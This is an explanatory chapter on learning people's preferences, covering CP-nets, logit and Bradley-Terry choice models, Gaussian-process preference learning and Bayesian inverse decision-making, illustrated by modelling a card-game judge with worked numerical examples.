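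Suppose the modeller in the lunch example knows everything except the four wine levels. Every plan includes a wine, so no plan is necessarily optimal yet. The modeller asks about fish with white wine, and the diner says 1. Fish with white wine at noon and a swim at 3pm now scores 1, the highest possible score, so the modeller can leave the other three levels blank. If the diner had said 0.6, the plan would score only 0.6, and the modeller would have to ask about the other wines.

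In this way, a program could sometimes stop after eliciting only 10% of the missing values, the lowest figure Rossi and colleagues give. Some programs also account for differences in cost between questions. One that Rossi and colleagues describe assigns each missing item a cost and a probability that the answer will be favourable, and uses both to guide its search.

A modeller who cannot ask the agent about its missing preferences has to look for an option that is good on the known ones and stays good whatever the missing ones are. A card player is usually in this position.

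### Learning a CP-net with two features

To learn a CP-net, the modeller has to find its graph and its tables, but doesn't have to estimate any numbers. The most useful evidence is a *swap*, a choice between two options that differ in exactly one feature. If the modeller already knows the feature's parents and the feature has two values, one swap fills one row of its table. A choice between options that differ in several features has more possible explanations.

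The three cards from the earlier example show the difference. The adjective is "Terrible" throughout. Card A is plain and close, B is funny and loose, and C is plain and loose. The judge picks B. Two binary features allow 12 acyclic CP-nets with complete tables, and before seeing this choice, the modeller has no reason to exclude any of them.

B over C is a swap, since both cards are loose. It tells the modeller that among loose cards the judge prefers funny to plain, which cuts the 12 candidates to six. B over A differs in both features and eliminates only one more. These five remain:

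| Humour | Fit | Does it put B above A? |
|---|---|---|
| funny ≻ plain | close ≻ loose | leaves them unranked |
| funny ≻ plain | loose ≻ close | yes |
| funny ≻ plain | if funny, close ≻ loose; if plain, loose ≻ close | yes |
| funny ≻ plain | if funny, loose ≻ close; if plain, close ≻ loose | yes |
| if loose, funny ≻ plain; if close, plain ≻ funny | loose ≻ close | yes |

The CP-net in the top row describes a judge who likes jokes and likes a good fit, and it is the one most people would guess. It is also the only one of the five that does not imply the judge's pick, so a modeller who requires a CP-net to imply every observation would reject it.

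Lang and Mengin (2009), in *The Complexity of Learning Separable ceteris paribus Preferences*, think this standard is too strict. In their example, someone prefers being rich to being poor and good weather to bad, and would take wealth with bad weather over poverty with good weather. These preferences are perfectly sensible, but no CP-net implies all of them, because CP-nets do not specify trade-offs. They therefore distinguish three standards of fit:

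- The CP-net *implies* the observations if it ranks every observed pair the way the judge did.
- It is *strongly compatible* with them if a single complete ranking agrees with both the CP-net and all the observations.
- It is *weakly compatible* if it contradicts none of the observations taken one at a time.

Weak compatibility suits data from several people. Everyone in a group may like both a fine dinner and $50 but disagree about which is better. No single ranking fits all their choices, but one CP-net can be weakly compatible with all of them.

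Lang and Mengin study a modeller who only watches, and they assume the judge's preferences are *separable*, meaning that no feature affects the preference over any other. These preferences give the simplest kind of CP-net, and a computer can quickly check whether one exists that implies the observations. They consider this test the least useful, but deciding whether a CP-net is strongly or weakly compatible with the observations is NP-complete. For weak compatibility, they translate each observation into a logical clause. B over A becomes "the judge prefers funny to plain, or loose to close". Existing satisfiability solvers can then search for a CP-net that makes every clause true, or as many as possible. If no observed pair differs in more than two features, a CP-net that satisfies every clause can be found quickly, if there is one.

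Conditional preferences are harder to learn. In *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*, Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009) prove that learning a CP-net from comparisons is intractable even under several simplifying assumptions. They then give an algorithm that works when the comparisons have a suitable form, as swaps do, and show that the CP-nets it finds predict unseen preferences accurately. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) explain in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* that a modeller can therefore efficiently learn a good approximation from randomly drawn swaps, provided that each feature has a limited number of parents.

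### How many questions it takes

In *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, Koriche and Zanuttini (2010) let the modeller ask questions as well as observe choices. In their example, a domestic robot lays out Susan's evening clothes, which have six features: coat, hat, jacket, trousers, shirt and shoes. The robot doesn't know that Susan prefers a red shirt if her jacket and trousers are the same colour and a white shirt if they differ.

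On the first evening, the robot lays out a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt, and Susan swaps the white shirt for a red one. The robot records "red shirt better than white". On the second evening the black trousers are dirty, so the robot lays out white ones with a red shirt, and Susan swaps the red shirt for a white one. The two corrections contradict each other unless her preference between the shirts depends on something else in the outfit.

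To find out which garment affects Susan's choice of shirt, the robot takes the second outfit and gives it the coat, hat and jacket from the first. It asks whether she would now prefer the red shirt. She says no, so the robot swaps in the first outfit's trousers too, and she says yes. The trousers must be a parent of the shirt. Each question halves the list of possible parents, so finding one among n features takes at most about log₂ n questions. The robot will discover the jacket's influence later, from another correction.

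For an acyclic CP-net with r table rows and e arrows, the method needs at most r + e corrections and e⌈log₂ n⌉ questions, where n is the number of features the robot must consider. Susan's CP-net has six rows and two arrows, so with six features the robot needs at most eight corrections and six questions. With 1,000 features, it would still need at most eight corrections and only up to 20 questions. The guarantee assumes that every feature has two values, every comparison is a swap, and Susan never contradicts herself.

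How hard CP-nets are to learn also depends on the questions. Koriche and Zanuttini prove that any method that learns acyclic CP-nets from corrections alone will sometimes need a number of corrections that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of features. The proof uses judges whose preference over one feature depends on a small, unknown group of other features. An unlucky modeller can receive a long series of corrections that each eliminate only a tiny fraction of the possible groups. This doesn't conflict with the positive result of Dimopoulos and colleagues, because random swaps are rarely that unhelpful and an approximate CP-net, which is good enough for predicting the next card, is easier to learn than an exact one.

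Alanazi and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which the modeller can ask about swaps but receives no corrections. They calculate the *teaching dimension*, the number of comparisons that a teacher who already knew the CP-net would have to show to single it out in the hardest case. A modeller who has to choose the comparisons without knowing the answer cannot guarantee to need fewer. For complete acyclic CP-nets with 20 two-valued features, their formulas give:

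| Parents allowed per feature | Comparisons in the hardest case |
|---|---|
| none | 20 |
| at most one | between 40 and 59 |
| any number | 10,485,760 |

The last figure is the total number of swaps that exist, so in the hardest case a modeller would have to ask about all of them. Limiting the number of parents makes learning feasible. But even with at most one parent per feature, the number of swaps to ask about grows in proportion to the number of features. Susan's robot could ignore nearly all of a thousand features because her corrections pointed it to the ones that mattered. Without corrections, a modeller has to check every feature in turn. Alanazi and colleagues also found that Koriche and Zanuttini's estimate of the fewest queries any method could need is wrong when features have many parents, though the method itself is still close to optimal.

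### Judges who contradict themselves

A single wrong answer can mislead a search that halves the set of possible causes with each question. If Susan had answered the first question wrongly, the robot would have gone on to investigate the coat, the hat and the jacket, none of which had made her change her mind.

Researchers have dealt with errors in several ways, depending on what they count as an error. Alanazi and colleagues adapt their algorithm for CP-nets with at most one parent per feature to a judge who gives a limited number of wrong answers, and they assume the worst about which answers are wrong. Labernia and colleagues' online algorithm, as Alanazi and colleagues describe it, learns one CP-net for a whole group from a stream of swaps. Labernia and colleagues treat an individual's departures from the group's preference as noise, and prove that the result closely approximates the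 group's CP-net. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* also allows for incoherent answers, and tests its algorithm on synthetic and real data. A card player should be wary of treating individual taste as noise, because the player wants to know how one judge differs from the group.

*Probabilistic CP-nets* build the variation into the tables. Each row gives the probability of each ordering instead of fixing one. Suppose a diner's favourite main course is fish with probability 0.8, the favourite wine is white with probability 0.9 if the dish is fish, and it is red with probability 0.7 if the dish is meat. Multiplying along the graph gives the probability that each meal is the diner's favourite on a given day:

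| | White | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Meat | 0.06 | 0.14 |

An occasional order of meat with white wine no longer refutes the model. It is simply an unusual day.

### Learning from chosen items alone

The table also suggests a way to learn without any comparisons. A restaurant can count how often each meal appears on its receipts and estimate the probabilities from those counts. Damien Bigot, Jérôme Mengin and Bruno Zanuttini worked out such a method in 2014. Gimenez and Mengin (2024) point out one gap in it in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, which is that frequencies show that dish and wine are linked but not which one depends on the other.

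The four frequencies above produce different CP-nets depending on which variable is assumed to depend on the other. If the wine depends on the dish, the most probable orderings are fish over meat, white with fish, and red with meat. If the dish depends on the wine, they are white over red, fish with white, and meat with red. Both CP-nets put fish with white wine at the top, but if only red wine is left, the first ranks fish higher and the second ranks meat higher. Bigot and colleagues settle the direction by asking the user to compare pairs of options.

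Gimenez and Mengin learn CP-nets directly from sales records. A CP-net can describe an item by listing only the features on which the item departs from the preferred value. In the lunch CP-net, the perfect fish lunch needs no description at all, and "meat" is enough to describe meat with red wine at 1pm and a swim at 3pm. Meat with white wine at noon and a swim at 2pm needs all four features. If popular items are mostly ones that buyers like, a good CP-net will give them short descriptions. The program therefore tries adding, removing and reversing arrows, and keeps a change when it shortens the combined length of the descriptions and the CP-net. Finding the best CP-net is NP-complete, so the program stops at one that no single change improves. The number of sales it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but exponentially with the number of parents per feature.

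They tested the method on Renault's sales records for three car models, each covering a year and between about 15,000 and 27,000 cars. After learning from 80% of the sales, the program predicted each choice as a simulated buyer configured the remaining cars one feature at a time. With one CP-net for all buyers of a car model, 85% to 91% of the predictions were correct. Dividing the sales into three groups of similar cars, with a CP-net for each, raised this to between 88% and 93%. Part of the improvement probably comes from separating buyers with different tastes, though the records contain no information about the buyers. Bayesian networks, which model the probabilities directly, were more accurate on two of the datasets but up to a hundred times slower, and failed to finish the third within 72 hours.

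Two recent papers combine explicit preferences with other kinds of machine learning. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) pairs active learning, in which the program chooses its own questions, with maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the parameters that make the answers most probable. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, to explain the preferences a neural network has learned. The rules include weak constraints, which rank the possible solutions without ruling any out. This method could suit a card player whose neural network predicts a judge's choices well but does not explain its predictions.

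### What a card player gets to see

These methods need evidence that Apples to Apples hardly ever supplies. The judge doesn't rate cards, so Rossi and Sperduti's method has no ratings to match. Counting winners, as with the cars, is misleading because a judge can choose only from the cards on the table, whereas a buyer could configure almost any car. If everyone plays jokes for gloomy adjectives, jokes will win nearly every gloomy round even when the judge doesn't care for them.

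B and C formed a swap mainly because that example had only two features. Suppose a modeller describes each card by ten independent two-valued features, such as whether it names a person and whether it is old-fashioned, with both values equally common. Two random cards then differ in exactly one feature with probability 10/2¹⁰, or about 1%. A slate of four cards yields three comparisons, so a player would see a swap about once every 34 rounds.

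A player can't easily arrange a swap either. The player would need a card that matches an opponent's in every feature but one, and the opponents play theirs face down. And if the judge's taste for jokes depends on the adjective, a swap under "Terrible" doesn't fill in any row for "Charming" in the judge's preference table.

The player mostly sees one card beat others that differ from it in many ways at once. If the judge's preferences are separable, each such win adds a clause of the form "the judge prefers funny to plain, or loose to close, or old-fashioned to modern". A clause with ten alternatives excludes only one in 1,024 of the possible CP-nets.

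## Estimating utilities from a judge's picks

The modeller can learn more from such a win with a *choice model*, which gives every card on the slate a probability of being the judge's pick. A judge who picks B nine times out of ten and C once no longer contradicts the model, and the nine-to-one ratio shows how strongly the judge prefers B to C. When one card beats others that differ from it in ten ways, the modeller can adjust ten weights slightly instead of ruling out one CP-net in 1,024.

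### Utility plus noise

The idea that a judge's liking for each card varies from round to round goes back to the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone in 1927. In a *random utility model*, card i has a fixed utility uᵢ, and each round adds random noise εᵢ to it. The judge picks the card with the highest total, uᵢ + εᵢ. The noise covers everything the modeller's utilities leave out, such as the judge's mood, a misread card or a private joke.

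McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that one judge whose utilities vary between rounds produces the same choice probabilities as a random sample of judges who each have fixed utilities and choose once. A modeller who pools single picks from many judges therefore cannot tell whether each judge's utilities vary or the judges differ from each other.

The probabilities depend on the shape of the noise. Thurstone used the normal distribution, which gives the *probit* model. It has no simple formula for slates of more than two cards. The Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability that ε is at most t is exp(−e⁻ᵗ), does give one. Suppose card i's total comes to x. The density of that event is exp(uᵢ − x) · exp(−exp(uᵢ − x)), and each rival j stays below x with probability exp(−exp(uⱼ − x)). Multiplying these together gives

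exp(uᵢ) · e⁻ˣ · exp(−S e⁻ˣ), where S is the sum of exp(uⱼ) over the whole slate.

Integrating over every possible x leaves

P(judge picks i) = exp(uᵢ) / S.

This is the *logit model*. McFadden showed that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only the Gumbel distribution leads to this formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that, for pairs, normal and Gumbel noise usually give very similar fitted models.

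The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. His *choice axiom* starts from each card's probability of winning when the judge chooses from the whole box. To get the probabilities for a smaller slate, the modeller drops the missing cards and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If B would win 2% of the time against the whole box and A 1%, B should beat A two times out of three when they are the only cards. Using the logarithms of the whole-box probabilities as utilities gives the logit formula.

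McFadden recalls in his Nobel autobiography, *Daniel L. McFadden*, that he turned Luce's theory into a practical statistical model in 1964 to help a graduate student analyse how California's transport department chose freeway routes. He also linked it to the economic theory of choice, using the work of Thurstone and the economist Jacob Marschak.

### Pairs and rankings

With only two cards, the logit model becomes the *Bradley-Terry model*:

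P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge choosing between two cards of equal utility picks each one half the time. If one card's utility is higher by 1, the judge picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. Ernst Zermelo devised the model in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

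The *Plackett-Luce model* extends the logit model to rankings. It assumes the judge picks a favourite from the slate, then a favourite from the remaining cards, and so on. If B, A and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being picked first, the ranking B, A, C has probability 0.6 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.45.

Some modellers break each pick into pairwise comparisons and apply Bradley-Terry to them. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a workable approximation that treats dependent comparisons as independent. If the judge likes cards A, B and C equally, the judge picks B with probability 1/3, but two independent wins for B against A and C would have probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

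Ignoring the dependence between comparisons can distort the estimated utilities. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) simulated 80 comparisons between room temperatures, giving each temperature one noise value that affected all its comparisons. A model that ignored the shared noise fitted it as part of the person's utility and understated the uncertainty in the result. The logit formula for a whole slate avoids this problem within each round, so a card player has no reason to split picks into pairs.

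### Fitting weights to picks

Suppose that utility is the weighted sum of association and humour suggested earlier:

u = w₁ × association + w₂ × humour, or u = w · x for short.

The modeller looks for the weights that make the observed picks most probable. Multiplying many probabilities gives tiny numbers, so it is easier to add their logarithms. The *log-likelihood* is

L(w) = Σ [ w · x(chosen) − ln Σⱼ exp(w · xⱼ) ],

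where the outer sum runs over rounds and the inner one over the cards on that round's slate. The *gradient* shows which way to change the weights to increase L fastest. For one round it is

x(chosen) − Σⱼ Pⱼ xⱼ.

The gradient of the log-likelihood for each pick is the chosen card's features minus the average features of the slate, weighted by each card's predicted probability. If the judge picks a card that is funnier than this average, the humour weight goes up.

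In the earlier example, card A scores 0.9 for association and 0.1 for humour, B scores 0.3 and 0.8, and C scores 0.2 and 0.2. The judge picks B. One update works like this:

1. Start with both weights at zero, so each card has probability 1/3.
2. Average the features over the slate: association is 1.4/3 = 0.467 and humour is 1.1/3 = 0.367.
3. Subtract these from B's features to get the gradient: (0.3 − 0.467, 0.8 − 0.367) = (−0.167, 0.433).
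4. Take a step of size 1, so the gradient becomes the new weights.
5. Recalculate the utilities, which are now −0.107 for A, 0.297 for B and 0.053 for C.

| Card | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The association weight is now negative, as if the judge disliked cards that fit the adjective. This happened only because A's high score pulled the slate's average above B's score. C has also moved ahead of A, but the judge's pick gave no evidence about which of the two they prefer, so after one round this ordering is a very unreliable guess.

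### More rounds, and a penalty on large weights

If the modeller keeps taking steps on this one pick, the weights never converge. A larger humour weight always makes B's win more probable, so the best fit is an infinite weight and a probability of 1. Fang and colleagues describe the same problem in the Bradley-Terry model, where an item that beats all its opponents gets an infinite utility. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that the estimates are finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten one in the other. The picks from a few evenings of Apples to Apples will hardly ever meet that condition for individual cards.

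*Regularisation* keeps the weights finite. The most common kind, *ridge* regularisation, subtracts (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) from the log-likelihood, so a larger weight is chosen only if it improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty. This is equivalent to a prior belief that the judge's weights are probably close to zero.

To see what more rounds do, suppose slates with these same scores keep coming up, and the judge picks B 60% of the time, A 30% and C 10%. The first row of the table uses only the original pick of B:

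| Rounds | λ | Association weight | Humour weight | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.14 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.23 | 2.02 | 0.56 |
| 10 or 100 | 0 | 1.95 | 2.66 | 0.60 |

By ten rounds the association weight is positive, so the judge does like a close association, but likes jokes more. The penalty stays the same size while the evidence grows, so it matters less with every round. Without the penalty, the model would reproduce the judge's frequencies exactly, but after only ten rounds those frequencies could easily be a fluke. Modellers usually choose λ by holding back some rounds and seeing which value predicts them best.

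The log-likelihood is also *concave*, so it has no local peaks below its highest point. Small enough steps uphill therefore lead to the best weights from any starting point. With Rossi and Sperduti's fuzzy constraints, a bad starting point could leave the constraints stuck on the wrong levels.

### Where the features come from

Because the weights belong to features, the modeller can predict how the judge will treat a card that has never appeared before. McFadden tested this kind of prediction on BART, a rail system then under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. His team surveyed travellers, fitted a model of how they chose between existing kinds of transport, and forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of trips to work. The official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden admits in ACCESS Magazine that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because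 it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus once BART was running.

The simplest features are scores that the modeller chooses by hand, like association and humour. A feature can also apply only under certain conditions. If a judge likes jokes only when the adjective is gloomy, the modeller can use separate humour features for gloomy and cheerful adjectives, each with its own weight. With only a few hand-chosen features, the modeller can estimate the weights from few picks, but will miss any taste they didn't think to score, such as the one for fantasy novels.

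*Word embeddings* avoid the scoring. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a program learns from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. The modeller can use the similarity between an adjective's list and a noun's as the association score. The modeller can also use the noun's numbers as features, which might capture a liking for fantasy because "Harry Potter" and "Dragons" tend to occur in similar texts. But a model with 300 weights and 20 picks can explain almost any set of picks, so it relies heavily on regularisation.

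A language model can read the adjective and noun together, and its internal representation of the pair can supply the features. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest version, in which utility is a weighted sum of the numbers in a text's embedding. Companies train chatbots with *reward models*, which use the same idea to predict which of two answers people will prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design, a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single score. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit the scores to human choices, usually pooled from many people.

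For modellers who only need the scores to be in the right order, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes ordinary classifiers as a more flexible alternative to Bradley-Terry.

### When the shape of the utility is unknown

A weighted sum assumes that if a little more humour helps a card, a lot more helps it more. A judge who likes mild jokes and dislikes outrageous ones breaks this assumption. The modeller could add a squared humour term, but would have to guess the shape of the judge's preference in advance.

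*Gaussian-process preference learning* doesn't require that guess. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, in this case over possible utility functions. It treats the utilities of any group of options as jointly normal, and a formula called a *kernel* sets how closely they are correlated. A common kernel for options described by one number is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

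where ℓ controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

In Benavoli's example, Alice is choosing the temperature of her home. Her utility has three peaks, one each for exercising, working and relaxing, so a straight line couldn't describe it. Benavoli sets ℓ to 1.5 degrees, which means the utilities of 18 °C and 19 °C have a correlation of 0.80, while those of 18 °C and 23 °C have almost none. If Alice's answers are consistent, each comparison rules out every utility function that contradicts it. The program then draws samples from the remaining functions.

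After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 °C, some samples put 20 °C above 18 °C for Alice and others put it below. After 40, nearly all of them put 20 °C higher, although she had still never compared the two. Benavoli also tried a version in which two of the first 19 answers were wrong. For this version, the program used a probit formula, which makes a function that contradicts an answer less probable instead of ruling it out. The result was again unclear after 19 comparisons and correct after 40.

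The spread of the samples shows which of the model's estimates are uncertain. A single set of fitted weights would have ranked 20 °C against 18 °C after 19 comparisons without showing that the ranking was unreliable. A modeller who can ask questions can use the spread to choose the next one, since comparing two options that the samples rank differently is likely to be more informative. A card player could use it to break ties between cards with the same estimated chance of winning, since playing the one with the more uncertain utility doesn't lower that chance and may improve later predictions.

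The standard method's main computational drawback is that its running time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so doubling the data makes it eight times slower. Approximations reduce the running time, and a card game produces too little data for it to matter. The lack of data is a bigger problem for a card player, because Alice needed more than 19 comparisons to settle one question about a single feature with 16 possible values, and a judge's taste in cards probably depends on many features.

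### Near-duplicate cards

In the logit model, the ratio between two cards' probabilities is exp(uᵢ − uⱼ), whatever other cards are on the table. This is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA. McFadden uses it in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* to show that a modeller studying how people choose homes can estimate the weights from each person's choice and a random sample of the homes they turned down. Similarly, a card player can fit the model by remembering the winning card and a random few of the losing ones.

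IIA fails when cards are close substitutes. Suppose the adjective is "Charming" and the judge is equally likely to pick "Romeo" or "Puppies". Another player then adds "Casanova", which this judge considers much the same as "Romeo". The judge should still pick "Puppies" about half the time and split the other half between "Romeo" and "Casanova". The logit model instead gives each card a probability of 1/3, so it underestimates "Puppies" and overestimates "Romeo", which could lead a player to submit the wrong card.

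The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's theory in 1960. McFadden illustrates it with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* uses the version best known to transport researchers, a choice between a car, a red bus and a blue bus. McFadden adds that changing the noise from Gumbel to independent normal doesn't help. Any model that gives each option an average utility and ignores how similar the options are has the same flaw. The flaw arises even when the judge's tastes never change, so it is separate from decoy effects, in which an extra option changes how people see the others.

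Duplicates can also reverse the estimated utilities. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on choices between answers from GPT-3.5, which were usually concise, and GPT-4, which were usually more informative. A large majority of the choices favoured GPT-4. The reward model correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher when each slate had one answer from each system, but it scored GPT-3.5's higher when each slate had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Suppose 70% of people prefer GPT-4's style and choose at random among its three answers. Each of those answers wins about 23% of the time, while the GPT-3.5 answer wins 30%. A logit model can fit these win rates only by giving GPT-3.5's style the higher utility. A card player who fits a model to a judge's picks from slates full of romantic figures could underestimate the judge's liking for romance in the same way.

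The *nested logit* model groups similar options into nests. In McFadden's example with three options, option 1 stands alone and options 2 and 3 share a nest. A parameter σ between 0 and 1 measures how similar the nested options are in ways the features don't capture:

P(1) = exp(u₁) / ( exp(u₁) + [exp(u₂/(1 − σ)) + exp(u₃/(1 − σ))]^(1 − σ) ).

With equal utilities, the cards in the "Charming" round get these probabilities:

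| σ | Puppies | Romeo | Casanova |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary logit) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| close to 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The modeller can estimate σ from the picks but must first decide which options belong in the same nest. This is harder with cards than with buses, because "Romeo" and "Casanova" may be interchangeable for "Charming" but very different for "Tragic".

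*Mixed logit*, which doesn't need nests, lets the weights vary from round to round and averages the logit probabilities over their distribution. Suppose the judge is in a romantic mood half the time, with a weight of +4 on romance, and in an unromantic mood the other half, with a weight of −4. "Puppies" beats "Romeo" half the time. Adding "Casanova" lowers the chance of "Puppies" only to 0.49, because the judge nearly always picks "Romeo" or "Casanova" when in a romantic mood and "Puppies" when in an unromantic one.

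The average usually has no simple formula, so a computer approximates it by drawing many sets of weights at random. With suitable features and a suitable distribution, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as the modeller likes. That flexibility makes it hard to fit to a few dozen picks. Even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the right mixture. Fang and colleagues cite a proof that different mixtures of Bradley-Terry models can give identical probabilities for every pair.

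### What the fit leaves undetermined

Adding the same constant to every utility multiplies the top and bottom of the logit formula by the same number, so it changes no probability. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 fit the picks exactly as well as 100, 101 and 102. The picks therefore show which cards the judge likes more than others, but not whether the judge likes any of them. Modellers usually fix the constant by setting one card's utility to zero or making the utilities add up to zero.

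For the same reason, a feature with the same value for every card on a slate doesn't affect that round's probabilities, so the gradient for its weight is zero whichever card wins. If every slate contained only romantic figures, like the "Charming" slate described at the start, the romance weight would never change from its starting value.

A modeller also cannot separate the size of the utilities from the amount of noise using the picks alone. A fuller version of the logit formula multiplies each utility by a scale parameter μ, with larger values meaning less noise. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of the noise as π²/(6μ²), so the standard deviation is about 1.28 when μ is 1. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* shows that the data determine only the products of μ and the weights. For example, a judge with weights of 1 and 2 and half as much noise makes each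 pick with the same probability as a judge with weights of 2 and 4. Modellers normally set μ to 1, which expresses the weights in units of noise.

Being unable to estimate the scale μ does no harm when predicting the same judge under the same conditions. But Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists and matters when the model is applied in a new setting. If the judge gets tired and picks more carelessly, weights estimated from picks earlier in the evening will give predictions that are too confident. In the extreme case, as μ approaches zero, all the cards' chances of winning approach equality, whatever their features.

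Comparing weights between judges is also risky. If one judge has a humour weight of 4 and another has 2, the first may care more about jokes or may just be more consistent. The ratio of a single judge's weights is safer to interpret, because consistency scales all of that judge's weights equally and cancels out. The judge who picked B in 60% of rounds had weights of 1.95 for association and 2.66 for humour, so an extra 0.1 of humour is worth about as much to that judge as an extra 0.14 of association.

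## Inferring preferences by inverting a model of the decision

Fitting a logit model gives the modeller a single best set of weights, but after one or two rounds many other sets fit almost as well. A modeller can instead consider a range of possible judges and shift belief towards the ones who would have been likely to make the observed picks. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, describe how this works:

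1. Write down a choice model, such as the logit model, for a judge with weights w.
2. Choose a *prior*, which gives the probability of each w before any picks.
3. After a pick, apply Bayes' rule:

P(w | pick, slate) = P(pick | w, slate) × P(w) / P(pick | slate).

The result is the *posterior*, which becomes the prior for the next round. The first term on the right, which comes from the choice model, is the *likelihood*. The denominator, the *marginal likelihood*, is the likelihood averaged over all the judges the modeller is considering, so it measures how predictable the pick was without assuming a particular judge.

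Ridge regularisation finds only the peak of the posterior that a normal prior centred on zero would give.

### Two possible judges

Suppose the modeller considers only two kinds of judge and thinks them equally likely. The literal judge puts a weight of 3 on association and 0 on humour, and the humorous judge does the reverse. The judge sees the usual slate: A is close but plain (0.9, 0.1), B is loose but funny (0.3, 0.8), and C is neither close nor funny (0.2, 0.2). The judge picks B.

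For the literal judge, the utilities are 2.7, 0.9 and 0.6, which gives B a probability of 0.13. For the humorous judge, they are 0.3, 2.4 and 0.6, which gives B a probability of 0.78. The humorous judge is six times as likely to pick B, so observing that pick raises the probability that the judge is humorous from 0.50 to 0.86.

The same pick means something different on another slate:

| Slate | Literal judge picks B | Humorous judge picks B | Probability of humorous judge after the pick |
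|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| A, B | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| B, C | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Nearly all the evidence in this round comes from the judge's rejection of A. Without A, the probability only reaches 0.60, since either judge would probably choose B over C. Removing C instead changes almost nothing.

The prior matters too. If the modeller had thought literal judges nine times as common as humorous ones, the same pick from the full slate would have raised the probability of a humorous judge to only 0.40. A second pick of B from that slate would raise it to 0.80, so with enough rounds the modeller can recover from a poor prior.

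A modeller who leaves the right judge off the list of candidates can't recover, because Bayes' rule only divides belief among the candidates listed. If this judge picks B because the noun on it comes from a fantasy novel, the modeller will grow steadily more certain that the judge likes jokes. The usual precaution is to allow a continuous range of weights. Jern and colleagues do this by drawing millions of random sets of utilities from the prior, weighting each set by the probability of the observed choice under those utilities, and averaging.

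### Reading a preference straight off the choice

An older psychological theory of how people infer preferences uses no model of the decision. In this *feature-based* approach, the observer looks at surface features of the choice as a whole, such as how many options the person turned down, and infers a preference directly from them. Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed an influential version in 1965. One of their rules is that a choice is especially informative about an attribute that only the chosen option had. If Alice orders the only boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich, she probably likes eggplant.

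If the box Alice ordered was the only one with eggplant and also the only one with a cookie, a feature-based observer needs another rule for boxes with two unique attributes, and a way to settle conflicts between rules. Inverse decision-making needs neither, because such rules follow from the choice model. Alice would be likely to order this box if she liked eggplant or if she liked cookies, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of both preferences, but each by less than if it were the only explanation.

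### Ranking 47 choices

To find out which account describes people better, Jern and colleagues gave 85 undergraduates a set of 47 cards. Each card showed an imaginary person's choice of one bag of candy from a set of one to five bags, and the chosen bag always contained candy X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. For 42 of the students, the cards showed electric shocks to different parts of the body instead of candies, and the question was how well the person tolerated shock X.

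The inverse model started with a normal prior on each candy's utility, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. These are some of its estimates for X after one choice, with the average rank the students gave the same card:

| Chosen bag | Rejected bags | Model's estimate for X | Students' average rank (47 = strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, A, B, C | D | 4.00 | 12.6 |
| X | A | 4.61 | 30.5 |
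| X | A; B | 4.88 | 37.7 |
| X | A; B; C; D | 5.16 | 42.3 |
| X | A, B, C, D in one bag | 5.73 | 44.4 |

Nearly anyone would take four candies over one, so the first choice barely changes the estimate of the chooser's preferences. Taking one candy over a bag of four is the strongest evidence in the set.

Jern and colleagues tested two versions of the inverse model. One ordered the cards by the estimated utility of X, and the other by the probability that X was the person's favourite. They also tested two cut-down rivals, each of which used only part of Bayes' rule. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's order and the students' average order, where 1 means the orders are identical:

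| Model | Candy | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated utility of X | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability that X is the favourite | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Likelihood only | −0.51 | −0.28 |
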